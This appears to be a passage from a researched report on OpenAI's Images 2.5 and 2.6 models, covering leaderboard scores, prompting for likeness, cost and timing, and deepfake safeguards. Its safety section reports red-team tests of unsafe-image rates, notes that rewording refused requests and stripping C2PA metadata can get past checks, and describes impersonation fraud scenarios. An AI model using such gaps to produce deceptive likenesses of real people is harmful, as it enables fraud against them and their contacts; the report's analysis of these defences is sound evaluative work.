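This single snapshot is a fairer comparison than the firm's pages for individual models, which put GPT-Image-2 slightly ahead of Flare but use scores from different dates. The settings again had matching token counts.

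For these votes, the models made pictures from text alone, without reference photos. The leaderboards for edited images are more relevant to OpenAI's claim about likeness.

### Where the models stand on image editing

The day after the launch, Sunburst ranked first, Flare second and GPT-Image-2 third on Arena's leaderboards for generating images and for editing a single image, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5*. On the generation board, Sunburst had only 3,149 votes and Flare 2,856, compared with 78,731 for GPT-Image-2. Arena gave both Sunburst and Flare a possible rank of first or second, so their order was still unsettled.

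On November 16, ten weeks after the 2.5 models joined its boards, Arena (2026) still listed Sunburst and Flare first and second for editing a single image. Its board for requests with several input images had the same top two. The table includes the percentage of votes each new model is expected to win against GPT-Image-2.

| Leaderboard | Sunburst | Flare | GPT-Image-2 | Sunburst's share | Flare's share |
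|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, from text, September 9 | 1,421 | 1,399 | 1,381 | 56% | 53% |
| Arena, one input image, November 16 | 1,519 | 1,484 | 1,462 | 58% | 53% |
| Arena, several input images, November 16 | 1,527 | 1,475 | 1,455 | 60% | 53% |
| Artificial Analysis, from text, soon after launch | 1,195 | 1,189 | 1,171 | 53% | 53% |
| Artificial Analysis, editing, soon after launch | 1,181 | 1,162 | 1,122 | 58% | 56% |

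Only the gaps between models' scores can be compared across boards. Sunburst led GPT-Image-2 by 57 points on Arena's single-image board and by 59 on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, so two separate groups of voters gave it almost the same advantage.

On both sites, Sunburst gained more in editing than in making pictures from text, the opposite of what happened in April. On Artificial Analysis' boards, GPT-Image-2 was 66 points ahead of GPT Image 1.5 in making pictures from text but only 20 ahead in editing. Sunburst then added 24 points in making pictures from text and 59 in editing. This fits OpenAI's account that Images 2.5 improved editing and the use of reference photos.

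The shift in quality settings doesn't appear to have distorted Arena's comparison much. Arena tested GPT-Image-2 at "medium" and listed a median cost of 6 cents for a single-image edit, compared with 5 cents for both 2.5 models. Since OpenAI charges the same per token for all three, they probably used similar numbers of tokens.

Flare's lead over GPT-Image-2 has shrunk since the launch. Carat calculated from the launch-week scores that Flare was 30 points ahead for edits of one image and 47 ahead for edits with several. By mid-November those leads were 22 and 20 points. Sunburst's leads shrank less, from 59 to 57 points for one image and from 81 to 72 for several.

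Early scores often move as votes accumulate. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on October 26 the site began counting image votes from its agent mode, in which models carry out longer tasks. People using that mode may ask for different kinds of pictures, so some of the movement could come from their votes.

Images 2.6 hadn't overtaken its predecessor on these boards in its first twelve days. On the single-image board, Sunburst 2.6 scored 1,481, 38 points below Sunburst 2.5. Flare 2.6 scored 1,461, 23 points below Flare 2.5 and level with GPT-Image-2. Arena ran both 2.6 models at "medium", and Flare 2.6 cost only 3 cents per edit, so they might have scored better at a higher setting. For developers who care most about editing quality, the newer version may not be the better choice at every setting.

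A smaller blind comparison had a similar result to the large boards. BudgetPixel (2026), an image service with its own arena, recorded 334 votes between GPT-Image-2 and Sunburst by October 12. Sunburst won 166, GPT-Image-2 won 129 and 39 were ties. Excluding ties, Sunburst won 56%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But GPT-Image-2 ranked first of 24 models in the arena's "glamour" category, so the model that leads overall doesn't necessarily lead for every kind of picture.

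### Why votes don't measure likeness

Artificial Analysis shows voters edits that different models made from the same photo and instruction, and they choose the one they prefer. The firm recruits a panel of voters through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. It counts public votes only if they were cast before 2026, so all the votes for the 2.5 models come from the panel.

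Panel members looking at a stranger's photo can check for obvious changes, such as a different nose or a missing beard. But if the edit turns the head to the side, they can only judge whether the profile is plausible, whereas someone who knows the person well, such as a sister, would know whether it was right.

Voters also judge several qualities at once. If one edit has better light and smoother skin but narrows the jaw slightly, and the other keeps the jaw accurate but has dull light, many voters would choose the more attractive picture, and some wouldn't notice the jaw. A model could therefore gain votes by making people more attractive, even if they looked less like themselves.

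Many edits don't involve a face, such as changing lettering, removing a background or placing a product in a new scene. If a fifth of the requests on a board involve faces, a new model that wins 60% of the other votes but only half of the votes on faces would still win 58% overall, the same share that the editing scores imply for Sunburst. Sunburst might therefore be no better at preserving people's likeness, or it could equally have improved more at that than at other edits.

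Votes also only compare two models with each other, so one model wins even if neither image looks like the woman in the photo. Leaderboard scores can therefore rise while the share of recognisable portraits remains unknown.

Even so, the editing boards give some support to the claim about likeness. Voters see the original photo, so an edit that visibly changes the subject should lose votes. The 2.5 models gained most on the boards where preserving the subject matters, and Sunburst's lead was largest for requests with several input images. Such requests include putting a person from one photo into clothes from another, which is close to what OpenAI promised.

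### How much can a handful of reviews show?

Reviewers reported results for a person in four tests: one portrait from PhotoWorkout, two from Tom's Guide and one series of edits from Carat. They judged all four successful. That is encouraging, but even if Images 2.5 got half of all faces wrong, it would still succeed four times in a row in one of every 16 attempts on average. A tester would need about 29 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that fewer than one portrait in ten fails.

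The pictures that reviewers publish aren't a random sample either. Jones showed results for his two favourite prompts out of seven. Reviewers can also discard a bad picture and generate another, and most don't say how many attempts they made. De Rosi was clearer than most about his method. He said he used one prompt per photo and no manual cleanup, though he chose the four photos himself.

The reviewers also knew which model they were using and what OpenAI had said about it. A reviewer who has read that faces will look more recognisable may look for the resemblance and excuse a small change around the eyes. One who has read complaints about noise may notice grain they would otherwise have missed. A blind test removes both effects because the judge doesn't know which picture came from the new model.

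Small reviews are better at showing what a model can do and where it goes wrong. One successful portrait proves that Sunburst can relight a face without replacing it, and one smeared menu board proves that Flare can fail on small type. But a person choosing between versions needs to know how often these things happen, and single examples can't show that.

None of the reviews and leaderboards described here used face recognition to compare the results with the original photos. A fairly ordinary study could make the comparison. If the share of recognisable portraits rose from 70% with Images 2.0 to 85% with 2.5, for example, a tester would need roughly 120 portraits from each model to detect the gain reliably. At about five cents each, generating 240 portraits would cost around $12. Most of the effort would go into finding enough people to supply photos and friends of theirs to judge the results.

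## How do you get a good likeness without waiting longer than necessary?

A suitable photo and a clear request reduce the number of attempts needed to get a good picture, while the model and quality setting largely determine how long each attempt takes. OpenAI gives detailed advice on all of this but doesn't publish measurements of how much following it improves likeness.

### The steps in ChatGPT and the API

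The best photo to start with is a sharp close-up that shows the person with an angle and expression similar to what the user wants, so the model has less to fill in.

In the ChatGPT app, you can attach a photo with the "+" button, select "Create image", then write and send your request, as Tom's Guide did.

The user can correct the result by describing the change in the conversation, or by opening the picture and highlighting an area first. OpenAI suggests also naming the area in the prompt, a sensible step because edits can spread beyond the highlight.

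Developers use the API's edit request, which takes one or more photos and a prompt. Despite its name, it also handles new pictures based on reference photos. The steps are:

1. Choose Flare or Sunburst by name.
2. Attach the photos, with the one to edit first, because a mask applies only to the first image.
3. Write the prompt, referring to the photos by number.
4. Set the size and quality explicitly, since "auto" makes attempts harder to compare.
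5. Save the result with its settings, token count and time.

OpenAI recommends the Image API for a single picture and the Responses API for editing through a conversation. The Image API is also safer for a carefully worded list of features, because in the Responses API a chat model rewrites the prompt. The Responses API can be cheaper for repeated edits because only it has OpenAI's lower price for cached photos, but you also pay for the chat model's tokens.

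If a request fails because of a temporary server problem, a program can wait briefly and try again. After a safety refusal, OpenAI advises changing the prompt or photos before trying again.

### Writing the request

OpenAI advises giving every reference photo a number and a role, such as subject, clothing or background. Otherwise the model has to infer which photo to take the face from, and it could use the wrong person's face or mix two people's features. OpenAI's April 2026 guide, *Creating images with ChatGPT*, also recommends a small set of photos because it's easier to manage.

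The user should then specify what to change and what to keep, for example by writing "Change only her clothes" and listing the things that should stay the same. The list helps because the model appears to redraw the whole picture, so it can alter things the user never mentioned. For small edits, OpenAI suggests also listing the contrast, colour saturation, camera angle and surrounding objects.

Naming specific features, such as a gap between the front teeth or a mole on the left cheek, gives the model more guidance than "keep her likeness" and gives the user something definite to check. The features listed shouldn't contradict the rest of the request, though. For example, the model can't show her laughing and also keep the expression from a photo where she isn't.

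Describing a scene with visible details also works better than using general praise. For example, OpenAI says "soft natural light from a window on the left" is usually more reliable than "beautiful lighting".

Once there is an image to improve, OpenAI recommends using it as the input for the next edit, asking for one change and repeating the details to keep. Making one change at a time lets the user see which instructions helped and which made the image worse. Repeating the details makes the model less likely to change them.

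For a series of pictures, such as a children's book, OpenAI suggests making one picture of the character and reusing it for each new scene. Starting every page from that first picture also prevents small errors from building up from page to page.

OpenAI doesn't follow all of this advice in its own examples. Its prompt for dressing a woman refers to "the provided clothing images" without numbering them, and its prompt for the woman running from a bear doesn't list facial features to preserve. A simple request can evidently be enough, so the extra detail is most useful when there are several people or the first attempt has failed.

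### Example: a portrait and three pieces of clothing

Suppose a man wants to see his sister in a new outfit. He has a portrait of her and photos of a green coat, a striped jumper and a grey scarf. He could write:

> Image 1 is a portrait of my sister. Image 2 is a coat, image 3 is a jumper and image 4 is a scarf. Dress her in all three, with the coat open and the scarf hanging loose below her chin. Change only her clothes. Keep her face, freckles, the mole on her left cheek, hair, expression, body shape and pose as they are in image 1. Keep the background and framing, and match the light on the clothes to the light in image 1. Don't add jewellery, text or logos.

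The prompt includes "below her chin" because a scarf could otherwise cover her jaw and make the likeness harder to check. Matching the light matters because shops often photograph clothes under bright, even light, which could make the outfit look pasted on.

The model could still get details wrong, such as giving the coat four buttons instead of three or making the jumper's stripes too wide. A bulky coat could change how wide her shoulders look, and the model might smooth away some of her freckles. If the clothing photos show people wearing the items, the man should crop out their heads first, so that his sister's face is the only one in the reference photos.

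Suppose the face is right but the coat has an extra button. He could attach the new picture, the coat photo and the original portrait, and write:

> Edit image 1. Give the coat three buttons, as in image 2. Change nothing else. Image 3 shows what she really looks like, so keep her face, freckles and mole true to it. Keep her hair, expression, pose, the other clothes, the light and the background as they are in image 1.

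OpenAI advises passing along the previous result. Attaching the original portrait again as well should reduce drift in the likeness, because the model can work from the real face as well as a generated copy. This costs slightly more and may take slightly longer.

If the face had been wrong instead, he should have rerun the first request with the original portrait. If he had edited the bad picture, the model would have had to repair a wrong face when it could have started from the right one.

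### Choosing a model and quality setting

For new work, OpenAI recommends starting with Flare if speed matters most and Sunburst if the picture has to meet strict demands. If Sunburst's pictures are good enough, the developer should try Flare with the same prompts and photos, and switch only if its pictures are also good enough and arrive sooner.

Testing Sunburst before Flare, the fast model, makes errors easier to diagnose. If a developer starts with Flare and it gets a face wrong, they can't tell whether the model, the prompt or the photo caused the error. If Sunburst has already succeeded with the same prompt and photo, the model is the likelier cause.

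A fair comparison keeps the prompt, reference photos and picture size the same, and repeats each request several times. The test set should include difficult cases, such as faces, exact lettering and unusually shaped products. OpenAI also advises testing a whole series of edits, because a model can do well on each edit and still drift over the series.

OpenAI also suggests keeping the quality setting the same for a first comparison. This works between Flare and Sunburst, which use the same number of tokens at matching settings. It works less well for someone moving from GPT-Image-2, because "high" on that model corresponds to "max" on version 2.5.

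If the pictures aren't good enough, OpenAI recommends trying a higher quality setting before rewriting the prompt. Once they are, the developer can lower the setting to find the lowest one that still produces good enough pictures. OpenAI advises using "xhigh" and "max" only when they fix a problem that lower settings don't, and it warns that a higher setting won't improve every picture.

OpenAI suggests "low" for quick drafts. A draft can show whether the pose and outfit work, but it isn't a good test of likeness because the model renders less detail. Using "low" may not save much time either, since Flare's times at "low" and "high" were only a few seconds apart in Segmind's test.

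### Time per accepted image

OpenAI tells developers to track the cost per accepted image, and the same idea applies to waiting. If each attempt has the same chance of being good enough, the average time to get an acceptable picture is:

time per accepted image = (generation time + checking time) / acceptance rate

Tosea measured an average of 19.7 seconds for Flare and 27.7 for Sunburst at the same setting. Suppose a user accepts 60% of Flare's portraits and 90% of Sunburst's. These rates are invented because nobody appears to have published real ones.

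| | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time per attempt | 19.7 s | 27.7 s |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 90% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Time per accepted image, without checking | 32.8 s | 30.8 s |
| Time per accepted image, with 10 s of checking per attempt | 49.5 s | 41.9 s |
| Cost per accepted image, at 5.9 cents per attempt | 9.8 cents | 6.6 cents |

Flare is faster per attempt, but it takes longer to produce an acceptable picture and costs about 50% more. If checking took no time, Flare would need an acceptance rate of at least 64% to produce acceptable pictures as quickly as Sunburst does at 90%. With ten seconds of checking per picture, it would need 71%, because every rejected picture also wastes the time someone spends looking at it.

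Measuring the acceptance rate takes more attempts than most people make. If 12 of 20 Flare portraits are good, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range to tell which model is quicker overall. The rate can also vary between photos. If five attempts from one photo all fail in the same way, a different photo or prompt will probably help more than a sixth attempt.

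Developers can also ask for several pictures in one request. If each picture has a 60% chance of being acceptable, four pictures have a 97% chance of including at least one acceptable one. This can save time if the model makes them in parallel, but the developer pays for all four.

Making one change per turn can be faster than requesting several at once. Suppose a user wants three changes, each request takes 20 seconds, and each change succeeds half the time, independently of the others. All three succeed together only one time in eight, so repeating the combined request until it works takes 160 seconds on average. Making the changes one at a time, and repeating each until it works, takes 120 seconds on average.

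If each change succeeds 90% of the time, the combined request takes about 27 seconds and the separate ones take 67. They take equally long at a success rate of about 58%. Separate edits also give the face more chances to drift. It therefore makes sense to combine easy changes, as in the request for three items of clothing, and save single edits for corrections and difficult details.

### When part of the picture must stay identical

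When prompting isn't enough, users can do what OpenAI recommends to developers and paste the approved edit into the original. In the clothing example, the man would open both pictures in a photo editor, place the new one over the portrait and keep only the new clothes. This would leave his sister's face unchanged from the original.

The edit and the original photo have to line up before the user combines them. Version 2.5 can't return an image more than 3,840 pixels wide or tall, so a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel phone photo will come back smaller. The user then has to enlarge the edit, because shrinking the original would change the pixels they want to keep. A soft edge around the neck and hair can hide the join.

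This works only if the person's pose and the framing stay the same. If the man asked to see his sister in profile, the portrait would have no matching pixels to paste. He would have to accept a generated face or start with a photo of her in profile.

Lettering is easier to fix. The user can put the exact words in quotation marks and spell out unusual names letter by letter. If a name on a shirt still comes out wrong, adding it in a design program will probably take less time than several more attempts.

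### What changed with Images 2.6?

Most of this advice still applies to Images 2.6. In its newer guide, OpenAI again recommends numbering the photos, listing what to keep and making one change at a time. It suggests that developers first try the 2.6 version of the model they already use, whether Flare 2.5 or Sunburst 2.5. It makes sense to compare the results before switching, since both 2.6 models scored below their predecessors in Arena's votes on edited images in mid-November.

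The main addition for developers is a separate complexity setting, which affects planning rather than visual detail. Changing it is more likely to help than changing quality when objects are in the wrong places. OpenAI suggests comparing quality settings if the layout is right but the small text is unreadable.

OpenAI shows the effect with a paper-cut scene of a football team celebrating. At low and medium complexity, Sunburst 2.6 put a large banner in front of the players. At high complexity, it put the banner in the stands, which left more room for the team. OpenAI shows only one picture per level, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

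This kind of planning is useful for a new scene, but someone changing only a scarf doesn't want the model to rearrange anything else. Complexity defaults to high, so an old editing program may run at a setting that OpenAI considers riskier for small edits. OpenAI recommends starting those edits at low. It also advises leaving complexity at its default for a first comparison with an older model. For portraits, it makes sense to run a second comparison at low complexity, with the same quality setting, before rejecting the new model.

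With both the 2.5 and 2.6 models, developers can guide an edit by drawing marks. They send the marks as a separate transparent image with the same dimensions as the photo. In OpenAI's example, a red circle marks a striped vase, and the prompt is to turn the vase blue and remove the circle. Both 2.6 models did so, but OpenAI still tells readers to check the rest of the picture for other changes.

### Checks before using the picture

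The easiest way to check a result is to view it beside the original at the same size:

- Face: Compare the eyes, jaw, hairline, skin texture and any marks named in the request. If possible, ask someone who knows the person.
- Text: Read every word, including small labels and lettering on clothes.
- Objects: Count buttons and fingers, and compare logos, patterns and product shapes with the reference photos.
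- Background: Look for changes in anything the request didn't mention, especially near the edges of the edited area.

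## What risks come with convincing likenesses, and what checks apply?

The main risk is deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 warns that, without safeguards, the added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images. The warning is general and not based on measurements. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card included almost the same sentence in April, and OpenAI (2025) had already listed making pictures from other pictures as a new risk of GPT-4o's image generator.

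### One photo is enough for an impersonator too

A model that can reproduce a person's face from a single photo can be used for fraud as well as for harmless pictures. A woman could use it to make a birthday card showing her father as a sea captain, and a stranger could use it to show the same man in a hospital bed and ask his friends for money. Sunburst relit a portrait for PhotoWorkout without changing the face, and the same skill would serve either purpose.

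In 2022, an impersonator would have needed several photos of a person and the skill to train a model on them. Now one profile picture and a one-sentence prompt can be enough, unless a safety check stops the request. Faster generation allows more attempts, and a likeness that changes less between images makes it easier to produce a series of pictures of the same person. A series makes a fake account more believable than a single picture would.

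An impersonator can succeed with a poorer likeness than a family member would accept. A daughter will notice if her father's nose is slightly wrong, but a friend glancing at a phone may not, and someone who has never met him has nothing to compare it with. Images 2.0 was probably already good enough for many scams, so the upgrade to 2.5 may matter less for fraud than for personal uses such as birthday cards.

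### What can the checks catch?

OpenAI checks the prompt, any uploaded photos and the finished picture, which adds to the wait. Checking the photos together with the prompt matters most for likenesses, because a user can upload a harmless beach photo and ask for the swimsuit to be removed.

OpenAI says it has also expanded its monitoring beyond these live checks and runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors.

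These checks work best when the violation is visible, as with nudity or gore, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. The picture of the man in a hospital bed looks the same whether he asked for it as a joke or a stranger made it to defraud his friends. Blocking all such pictures to prevent fraud would also stop many harmless requests. OpenAI doesn't describe any step where the person in the photo confirms that they agreed.

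### How often did unsafe images get through?

OpenAI tested both 2.5 models and Images 2.0 with prompts written to provoke violations, then used an automated system to sort the results.

| Result | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked, no image shown | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's rate of unsafe images was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, and Flare's was 14% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance, and the test gives only weak evidence that fewer unsafe images got through. It gives good evidence that the new models turned more of these prompts into safe images, because the increases in safe images and the decreases in blocked requests were significant.

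Among the prompts that didn't end in a safe image, OpenAI's filters blocked 95.3% with Sunburst, 93.2% with Flare and 93.4% with Images 2.0. The filters blocked no larger a share with Flare than with the other two, so Flare's lower overall rate came from making more safe images.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and most people never write anything like them. The 1% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 3 billion images that people made each week were unsafe. The rates also don't measure how often someone would succeed by rewording a refused request and trying again.

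Four of OpenAI's categories relate most closely to misuse of real people's likenesses. OpenAI published only percentages, but they match the counts of prompts and unsafe images below.

| Category | Prompts (inferred) | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 0.52% (1 image) | 1.04% (2) | 2.07% (4) |
| Political | 282 | 0.35% (1) | 0.71% (2) | 1.06% (3) |
| Abuse | 118 | 1.69% (2) | 2.54% (3) | 2.54% (3) |
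| Other | About 914 | 1.64% (15) | 1.53% (14) | 2.08% (19) |

With so few failures, even large differences in percentage mean little. Sunburst's rate for sexual images was a quarter of that for Images 2.0, but the drop was from four images to one. Under the statistical test OpenAI used, a drop of that size can't produce a p-value below 0.25, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally safe.)

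OpenAI's figures don't show how often Sunburst fails on requests for fabricated pictures of real people. "Other" is the only category that OpenAI explicitly says includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, and it also covers religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and requests based on images. If 100 of its prompts asked for fabricated pictures of real people, and 10 of Sunburst's 15 unsafe images came from those, the failure rate for real people would be 10%, six times the published figure. The rate could also be zero, if none of the 15 came from those prompts.

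The sexual and political categories don't cover only likenesses of real people either, since their prompts may include invented people. OpenAI also says its automated labels may contain errors. The system card doesn't give a separate result for uploaded photos of real people, which would be far more informative.

### C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks

If a convincing fake gets through, OpenAI's remaining safeguard is to make the picture traceable to its tools. OpenAI attaches metadata to images from ChatGPT and the API, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

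C2PA metadata is a record stored in the image file, with details such as which tool made the picture and when. OpenAI signs the record cryptographically, so software can verify who issued it and detect later changes. This makes it strong evidence when present. But *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can easily remove the metadata before posting the picture.

SynthID is a watermark within the picture itself. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of the system, an encoder adds the watermark to the finished picture, and a matching decoder checks for it later. The method therefore works with any company's image model. OpenAI announced in May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, that it was adding SynthID because uploads, screenshots and file conversions can strip C2PA metadata.

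| | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | The issuer and, when available, the model and time of creation | That a supported tool probably processed the image |
| What often removes it | Uploading, screenshots, file conversion | Heavy cropping, strong compression, extensive editing |
| What it can't show | Who made the image, or whether the scene is real | The same, and usually less about the file's history |

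Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public verification page to check for both signals, and developers can do the same through the API. OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide tells developers to read the two results separately, because a file can contain one signal without the other.

A positive result doesn't show how much of the picture OpenAI's tools generated or changed, according to the company's help page about these signals. A real wedding photo with a tidied background could give the same result as a fake photo of a wedding that never happened. The signals also don't include the user's name or prompt, so the victim of a fake can't use them to find out who made it.

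A negative result proves even less, because the signals may have disappeared or the picture may come from another company's model. The same is true of Google's own detector, which covers four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

Users can add a more obvious signal by asking for a visible watermark in the prompt, as OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* help page suggests. That would keep the birthday card from misleading anyone, but an impersonator won't ask for one.

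### How well do the signals last?

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures that people had posted on X. None still had C2PA metadata, because X removes it on upload. OpenAI's tool found SynthID in 36 of them, or 18%, and in none of the pictures that weren't made with AI.

Most of the pictures never had a watermark, because OpenAI was still introducing SynthID, so the 18% doesn't mean that X removed it from the rest. Marked pictures began to appear on April 25, just over three weeks before OpenAI announced the change. The study shows that the watermark can survive posting on a site that strips all the metadata. Images 2.5 has used SynthID since its release, so repeating the study with its pictures would give a much better estimate of how often the watermark survives. Nobody appears to have done this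 yet.

Google DeepMind reported state-of-the-art durability for one variant of its SynthID watermark across a wide range of image changes. The company ran that test itself, and the result doesn't show how well the watermark survives when OpenAI's pictures are shared on social media.

Detectors can also mistake genuine photos for AI images. In October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Five disputed images are too few to establish an error rate, and they involved Google's detector, not OpenAI's. Still, such errors could help someone dismiss a genuine photo as a fake.

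Even a signal that survives helps only if someone looks for it. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. The labelling was inconsistent, even on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best. IPTC, the organisation behind a widely used photo metadata standard, dates the audit to March 2026 in *AI disclosure on social media*. It reports that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's AI but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they weren't reading the metadata field Meta used.

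The audit came before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so platforms may now label its pictures more reliably. But a friend who receives the fake hospital photo in a private message will probably see no label and has little reason to run a check. Calling the man would be a better way to find out whether the photo is real.

### Rules on photos of other people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also ban impersonation, fraud, harassment, defamation and nonconsensual sexual images. The likeness rule isn't among the changes OpenAI listed for November, so it probably already applied when Images 2.5 came out.

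This rule doesn't require consent for every upload. An obvious cartoon of a friend would probably be acceptable because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but a realistic picture of the same friend being arrested could break the rule. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter, prohibiting edits to any image of a real person without their explicit consent, whatever the style. OpenAI has since revised its usage policies and no longer repeats that requirement, but getting consent first satisfies both versions.

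The usage policies ban sexualised images of children, including AI-generated ones, and content that shames a minor's body or appearance. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says the company reports child sexual abuse material, in both uploads and requests, to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately bans the accounts involved. The policies don't generally ban uploading a child's photo, and they have no specific rule about a parent's permission. A parent can therefore make a birthday invitation from a family photo, but should ask the other parents before including their children. OpenAI notes that its rules don't replace legal requirements, which may be stricter.

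Uploading a photo also raises a privacy question, even if the finished picture is harmless. OpenAI says it trained Flare and Sunburst partly on information that users provide, after filtering to reduce personal information. It doesn't specify whether this includes reference photos, though it does say that it doesn't train on files submitted to its verification tool. Anyone uploading a picture of someone else should check the data controls in ChatGPT's settings first.

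### Reported misuse and Images 2.6

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly documented cases of someone using Images 2.5 to impersonate or abuse a real person. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not know that a picture is fake and investigators may not be able to tell which version made it. For example, the C2PA result in OpenAI's developer guide lists the model only as "gpt-image", so an investigator would have to infer the version from the date.

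For The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter used the previous version, Images 2.0, to make a realistic fake screenshot of Donald Trump giving a makeup tutorial on TikTok. The published prompt was one short phrase. The picture was only a test, but it shows that OpenAI's checks allowed at least some realistic, invented scenes with a public figure.

According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, a separate system card for Images 2.6 covers the model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and provenance. The 2.5 results apply only to the models and safeguards that OpenAI tested, so they can't replace tests of 2.6. OpenAI added animated GIFs in 2.6, and its app can now save a reference photo. Someone who agreed to one edited picture hasn't necessarily agreed to an animation, or to having their photo stored for later use.
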